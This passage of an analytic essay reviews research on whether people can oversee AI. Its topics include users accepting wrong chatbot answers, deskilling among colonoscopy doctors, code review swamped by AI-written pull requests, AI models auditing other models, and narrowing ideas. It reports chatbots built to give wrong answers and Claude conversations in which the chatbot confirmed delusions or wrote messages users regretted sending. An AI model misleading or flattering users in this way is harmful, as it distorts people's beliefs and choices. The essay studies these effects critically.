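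### Wrong answers from chatbots

A chatbot can explain its answers fluently, which may make its mistakes more convincing than a wrong mark on a scan. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

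In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted roughly 80% of its wrong answers. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

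Checking an answer to such a puzzle takes far less ability than finding it. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20. Most participants could presumably have done this sum, so it seems more likely that they didn't check than that they couldn't.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong advice, but in the second the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A 30-second limit lowered scores without clearly changing how often people followed the wrong advice. Money and feedback helped more. When participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice instead of 20%, PsyPost reports. They still accepted more than half of it, and few jobs provide feedback that quickly.

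Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people admit ignorance, a step that comes before checking. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI.

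In a later experiment, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2% with no money at stake, while those without AI declined 41%. Across the experiments that scored answers, people with no money at stake got 28% right without AI and 9% with it. Some of those with AI must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

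Marcoccia and colleagues designed the study as a trap, and they don't claim that AI is usually this inaccurate. Newer models got several of the questions right. The participants were not film experts, so the study shows what people do when they cannot judge an answer, and how reluctant they are to withhold judgment.

General knowledge of AI may not protect specialists from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received seriously wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received its ordinary suggestions. Since every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

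### When a person improves on the machine

A good checker rejects bad advice without overruling good advice, so a fair test has to count both kinds of mistake. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

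On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better. Combining them improved performance when people alone outperformed AI (g = 0.46) and reduced it when AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Two experiments by one research team illustrate the difference, with the same interface and equally accurate AI in both.

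| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this, but it would matter because overruling the AI can create errors as well as correct them. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so people who overrule the AI's classifications improve on it only if they are right more than half the time. In fact, they created four more errors per hundred reviews than they corrected.

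Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In an October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same averages. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

The update gives less support to the idea that skilled people make the combination of people and AI better. People with AI did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were stronger. The 2024 analysis had reported a gain in that second case, where beating people alone means beating the better of the two. The new comparison is exploratory, and only 54 experiments tested the AI by itself, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. But the evidence for a gain from skilled partners now comes mainly from AI systems that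 few people still use.

Experts can also fail to benefit from an AI that performs better than they do. In a trial with 50 doctors, which Sánchez calls the most rigorous he found on open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little, but the doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

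Several remedies might improve these results. Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, a radiologists' society. The payment experiments give some support to accountability. The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people alone. The update also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which leaves people spending less time approving work a machine has already finished.

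### Checking work that is better than one's own

Sceptics can accept all the evidence that expertise helps and still argue that the benefit is temporary, because the range of work people can usefully check shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions catches 90% of a system's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in 20% of 10,000 cases, she corrects 1,800 errors and creates 160. If it is wrong in 1%, she corrects 90 and creates 198, so her review adds errors overall even though she is as good at checking as before.

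In general, a reviewer helps only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

where p is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right answers the reviewer overrules. For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is about 2.2%. Below that she could still be useful by asking for a second opinion instead of overruling, but second opinions take time, and a person with a long queue (of AI-written code, for example) has little to spare.

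Even a skilled person may be unable to intervene. For example, no human is fast enough to step in during high-frequency trading, as Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A law can therefore require human oversight without giving anyone control.

One reply to the sceptics is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who looks at the footage can see that he has no weapon, without knowing how the system works. Sánchez thinks this may explain why AI has helped in breast screening and colonoscopy, where a doctor can inspect the spot that the system marks. Checking a diagnosis of a complicated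 illness is no easier than making one, because it takes much the same reasoning.

Verification also stops being easy when a system flags nothing. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but to confirm that an unmarked scan is clear she has to read the whole scan. The British screening readers did so badly in this situation. Easy verification therefore protects people mainly against false alarms and leaves them exposed to what the system misses.

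Other failures are invisible to any individual checker, however skilled. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not detect the pattern. Finding it took access to records and people with statistical skills, so in this case correcting the AI depended on an organised group rather than on the expert at the bedside.

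Formal proof checking offers a stronger guarantee. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. If the proof assistant is sound, mathematicians can rely on a proof too long or difficult for any of them to follow. Engineers can use the same method to prove that software meets its specification. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what people wanted, because a program can perfectly meet a bad specification. For most of what a society has to decide, such as whether a criminal sentence is fair or a school is good, nobody knows how to write the formal statement.

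The remaining reply is to use one AI system to check another. In *AutoAnalysis*, agents built on OpenAI's models selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and an agent built on an Anthropic model then audited random samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. It agreed with 90% of the decisions from the first screening and 83% of those from the full reading, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that agreement between two models does not establish accuracy, because models from different companies may make similar errors. The researchers also checked samples by hand, but describe this as a sanity check.

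Wood and Rebera add that some judgements cannot be reduced to rules for a second machine to apply. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter and miss the reasons for not attacking him. Their argument is philosophical, and they may underestimate what AI systems can learn without explicit rules.

Even capable models can fail at a simple check. Marcoccia and colleagues had planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to validate their sorting of participants' replies into real attempts and admissions of ignorance, but dropped the plan because both models were unreliable at the task. Two of the researchers had already sorted the replies by hand, so they had something to judge the models against.

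## What happens to doctors, programmers and everyday users

Experiments on how people check AI usually last an hour or two, and the participants know they are being studied. Studies of AI in daily use cover months and involve real patients, customers and personal problems, but most are not randomised.

### Doctors looking for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now analyze the video as the doctor watches it and draw a box around possible polyps.

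The best-known evidence that experts lose skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres and compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some of their other patients. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Every doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so they seem to have lost skill rather than never acquired it.

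In an earlier eye-tracking study, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps might keep searching less widely when working without it.

However, the Polish study was not randomised. Sánchez notes that patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may vary with the season. A heavier workload could also have made doctors less thorough. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell more in centres that started with higher rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. But chance alone would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has three unusually good months will probably do worse in the next three.

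The main comparison also pools the colonoscopies from each period instead of following each doctor from one period to the next. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, shows why this matters. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

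| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

Only two of the seven less experienced doctors improved between the first phase and the last, while three got worse and two stayed about the same. The average of their individual rates fell slightly, from about 32% to 30%. Their pooled rate still rose by more than four points, because three doctors with fairly low rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. A similar change in who did the work could have lowered the pooled rate in Poland without any doctor getting worse.

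Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore fade once AI is gone. That would ease worries about permanent damage, but a sudden breakdown would still be a concern because doctors would be used to having help.

The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss either. They are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss.

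### Weighing the loss against the gain

Doctors often find more adenomas during colonoscopy when they use AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients examined with AI and 46.6% of those examined without it. Experts improved significantly with AI, unlike those in Norway. However, the randomised trial in *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* found no significant gain in adenoma detection.

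A hospital that saw both the Danish gain of 12.5 points with AI and the Polish loss of 6 points without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if its doctors used AI in more than about a third of colonoscopies. But the Danish figure may overstate the benefit of AI. If the same doctors examined both groups of patients, and using AI had made them less attentive without it, then part of the 12.5 points comes from their worse performance without AI. If that part were 6 points, the hospital would have to use AI in nearly half of its colonoscopies to find adenomas in as many patients as it did before AI.

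These figures combine two countries with different patients, so they only illustrate the trade-off. Doctors at a hospital that nearly always uses AI could lose some unaided skill and still find more adenomas than before. The loss would matter to patients mainly if the system failed, a doctor moved to a clinic without AI, or the system missed a polyp. None of these studies measured the last case, but in the breast-screening experiment described earlier, readers missed more of the cancers that AI had missed when they used AI than when they worked without it.

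### Programmers with too much to review

The colonoscopy studies are evidence about the first step of the argument, whether people stay capable. Programmers' records are evidence about the second step, because programmers routinely check one another's work. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the product.

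In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

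AI probably caused much of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI use had raised output by about 50%. Other methods gave smaller estimates. The typical pull request also got longer, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

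The shares don't show how much the total grew, so the table converts them into counts. It starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that the earlier shares applied then.

| What people did | Early 2025 | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

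By this estimate, people commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Reviewers may have read some of those carefully, so comments are only a rough measure of engagement.

### What steady merge and revert rates show

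The share of the company's pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. This rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers were letting bad code through, because it would stay high if they approved everything without looking. The small fall may have happened because reviewers turned down more work, or because developers abandoned more drafts once AI made drafts easier to produce.

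Reverts, which undo merged changes, often because they broke something, are more informative. They made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence that they weren't constantly repairing AI-written code.

But reverts only capture faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change next year. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

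The same figures would also be consistent with the AI reviewers catching as many faults as people used to, in which case the company could rely less on human review without losing quality. It could test this by planting errors and comparing how many the AI and human reviewers catch.

The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other firms may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate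 fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout the period. But people had reviewed only about half of that group's work in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

Reviewers don't seem to check AI-written code less closely than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it covers drew more comments on average than those written by people. At He and colleagues' company, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other changes in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to get a human review.

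This suggests a shortage of time more than automation bias. The reviewers may have been as skilled as ever, but there was more code than they could read. Training them to spot errors would then help less than hiring more reviewers, accepting fewer changes, or deciding in advance which changes a person must read.

### People who ask AI for personal advice

Outside work, people also ask AI whether a partner is treating them badly or what to write to their family. These decisions have no equivalent of the revert rate for code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

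They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. This is different from losing a skill. Somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense, because they can still get where they want to go. A person can also keep every skill and still be disempowered, for example if they send a message that doesn't express what they feel.

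A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

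- **Reality distortion.** In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion, for instance that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion.** In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot.
- **Action distortion.** In a severe case, the user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the chatbot.

The conversations came from a single week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic's summary gives as roughly 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases each day.

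About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use.

In a smaller number of conversations, the researchers saw signs that the harm had already happened. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the chatbot had encouraged.

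### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, the false alarms alone would exceed the reported rate of 0.076%.

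The study may also have missed cases, because its first filter removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret taking advice often don't come back to tell the chatbot. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

One company's logs can show that a pattern exists and which topics it clusters around, but not how common it is on other chatbots, which have different users and flatter them differently. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a person became more dependent over time. They had no comparison group either. People took bad advice from friends, horoscopes and self-help books long before chatbots, and the logs don't show whether those who asked Claude ended up worse off than they would have otherwise.

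The evidence on trends is weaker still. Anthropic keeps most conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, for example, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any particular cause.

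Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. This was true even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. But users who had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret gave ratings well below average.

These ratings could give a company a reason to make its chatbot more harmful, since companies use people's preferences to train their models. To see whether this happens, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. The test did not show that training on preferences makes the problem worse, but it gives little reason to expect that such training will fix it.

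### From private conversations to public influence

Sharma and colleagues also connect these private conversations to gradual disempowerment. They expect that before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working alone. If those with AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, more and more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

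One of their examples shows how this could reach politics. Someone cares about a local forest that developers want to clear. She is short of time, so she asks a chatbot to write her comment for the public consultation, and the comment doesn't express her view. A single comment makes little difference, but if thousands of people did the same, officials could misjudge what the public wants, even if everyone involved could still write their own comment.

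This argument is about the third step, and the conversations don't test it. Sharma and colleagues did not trace any of them to a vote, a law or a company's decision, and the rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Their findings are more relevant to whether people form aims of their own.

### What people report about themselves

Logs don't show how much people thought about what they did, so researchers also ask them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

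This agrees with the experiments on checking, but a survey at one point in time cannot show that trust in AI makes people think less. Workers may instead trust AI with a task because the task is easy and needs little thought. People can also misjudge their own learning, as students in the school trial did. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence of whether anybody has lost a skill, though they are good evidence of how work with AI feels.

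Surveys are good evidence of whether people feel in control, because only people themselves can report how they feel. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reports that 59% of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 55% wanted more. Of the AI experts surveyed, 57% also wanted more control, so expertise in AI does not seem to remove that desire.

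These questions are about control over one's own life, which is only loosely related to societal control. Someone could turn off every AI feature on her phone and still have no say in how her employer or the tax office uses AI.

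## Whether AI narrows what people think about and work on

People could all keep their skills and still end up working on the same few questions. Whether this loss of variety would weaken society's control depends partly on whether varied groups make better decisions than uniform ones. This bears on the third step of the argument, which concerns how individual abilities combine.

### Why a varied group might beat the best individuals

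People who argue for variety often cite a computer simulation that Hong and Page (2004) describe in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the simulation, problem solvers searched a ring of 2,000 points for the highest one. Each point had a random height between 0 and 100, and each solver had a list of three numbers that set how far ahead it could look. Suppose a solver with the list 1, 4, 11 stands on point 194 of a smaller ring with 200 points. It looks one step ahead and moves to point 195 if that is higher. It then looks four steps ahead from wherever it stands, and then eleven, moving each time it finds a higher point. It repeats the list until none of the points it can see is higher.

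Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, so the group stops only at a point where every member is stuck. Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the best with a group picked at random. The table gives the average height each group reached over 50 trials.

| Set-up | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
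| 10 solvers, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, looking up to 20 steps ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won because the best solvers had similar lists and got stuck in the same places. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) reran the simulation with 20 possible look-ahead distances and printed the lists of two groups. Together, her ten best solvers used only 10 different distances, while ten random solvers used 19.

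The solvers in the random groups were also nearly as able as the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver averaged 87.3 working alone and the worst averaged 84.3. The simulation therefore can't show that a varied group of novices would beat specialists.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain their simulation. It assumes that a solver never ends up with a worse answer than it started with, and that no solver always finds the best answer. It further assumes that whenever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Under these assumptions, there are group sizes at which a random group is certain to beat a group of the best.

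Thompson, a mathematician, argues that this is trivial. She imagines six kinds of solver and picks among them by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group with all six kinds, which together always find the best answer. If she rolls 10,000 times and keeps the best fifty solvers, she will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best one. Together they do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails. The random group does better because it contains every kind of solver, but an employer never has fifty copies of each applicant to choose from.

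Thompson also tested groups with the maximum score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. They did worse than the median random group, so she concluded that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity. But the measure compares lists position by position, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different even though both solvers look the same distances ahead. Ten solvers can reach the maximum score while covering only ten distances. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses most of Thompson's mathematical criticisms but finds her point about randomness valuable.

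Thompson is right that the theorem is little guide to whom to hire. But the assumption she finds most artificial, that solvers can be exact copies, is much more realistic for software than for people. If a million people took a problem to the same AI system and all accepted the same answer, they would find no more than one person would.

### When experts do better

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. But they found that the "best" solvers had mostly been lucky. On one ring, the numbers 4 and 12 appeared in the lists of all nine top solvers, but on the next two rings neither number appeared in any top solver's list. Real expertise carries over to new problems, so somebody who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should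 also be good at judging next year's.

Grim and colleagues then gave neighbouring points similar heights, so that success on one ring better predicted success on another. With this change, groups of experts typically beat more varied groups. The outcome also depended on how members worked together and how many methods they could use.

*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) describes how political theorists have used Hong and Page's result to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. Hong and Page's models can't support such a general claim. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Studies of real groups have found both benefits and harms from diversity, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective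 learning*.

The simulated solvers also agree about which solutions are better, whereas people in politics often want different things. The strongest argument for variety is probably that it helps protect against unfamiliar problems, where past success is a poor guide to who will find the answer.

### Whether chatbots give everybody the same ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per question from each. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical texts score 1. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen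 models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers should be. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different questions as a reference, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that such pairs score only about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and often a format, so they will score high even if they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs like this typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

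In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the share expected from different ideas, so the models repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now warns that the pairs from different questions are not a matched baseline.

Neither team knows whether people would be more varied. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' test mentioned a river in 80.5% of their answers, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online for comparison, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. It may become difficult to find a sample of human writing that AI hasn't influenced.

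Users can get somewhat more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and the approach depends on users caring enough about originality to ask.

What people produce with AI matters more to a society than what AI produces alone. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of whom could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, which gave each writer a good reason to use AI, but these stories were also more like one another. The experiment used a single model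 that is now old, and results from a few sentences of fiction may not apply to political proposals or research plans.

### What scientists choose to study

Scientists may face the same conflict between personal and collective benefit. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model they trained to classify papers by title and abstract identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner.

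Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing papers in an abstract space, with work on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Studies that cited an AI paper also cited one another 22% less often, so more of them may have overlapped without the researchers noticing. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, could then receive less attention.

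The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so it doesn't support their summary that AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one doesn't make the whole narrower unless scientists abandon other topics to write the AI papers. Papers that share any other method might also cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general.

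Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who took up AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded, although they still had an advantage over non-adopters with similar early careers. Most of the data also cover older kinds of machine learning, and the results for chatbots are preliminary. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes the overall effect on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search near known ideas but discourage searching further away.

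Hao and colleagues also found that teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. This difference could matter more for variety in the long run. If AI is replacing junior researchers, fewer people will get the experience they need to pursue their own questions. But if AI lets the same number of juniors spread across more small teams, they might explore more questions.

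### When questions leave public view

What people contribute publicly may also become less varied. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that Kallel and El Louadi describe. The researchers compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general loss of interest in these forums is unlikely to explain the fall. Activity on Stack Overflow has continued to decline since.

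Programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that data from one platform cannot show whether they did.

Still, the move from public forums to private chats could reduce the variety of advice people see, even if they think just as much as before. Strangers on a forum can object to an answer or suggest a different approach, whereas a programmer alone with a chatbot may hear only one approach.

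### One source of advice or many

If AI companies train chatbots on their conversations with users, the chatbots may pool some of what people believe and pass it on to others as advice. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin, Ozdaglar and Siderius model what happens when an AI system learns from beliefs it has already influenced.

Each person in the model starts with one imperfect piece of evidence about an unknown number. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The ideal result is the simple average of all the evidence, and the "learning gap" is the distance between this average and the belief they agree on.

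Suppose 80 people in a large town have evidence that averages 10, and 20 people in a small town have evidence that averages 20. The average of all the evidence is 12. If people mostly listen to the large town, and the small town has only a tenth of the influence, everyone ends up believing 11. The learning gap is the difference between 12 and 11, which is 1.

AI enters this process through two rules:

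a′ = ρa + (1 − ρ)m

p′ = (1 − β)q + βa

Here a is the AI system's current answer, m is the weighted average of the beliefs it trains on, and ρ sets how much of its old answer the system keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. For each person, p is their belief, q is the average belief of the people they listen to, and β is how far they rely on AI. The values of a and p in the next period are a′ and p′.

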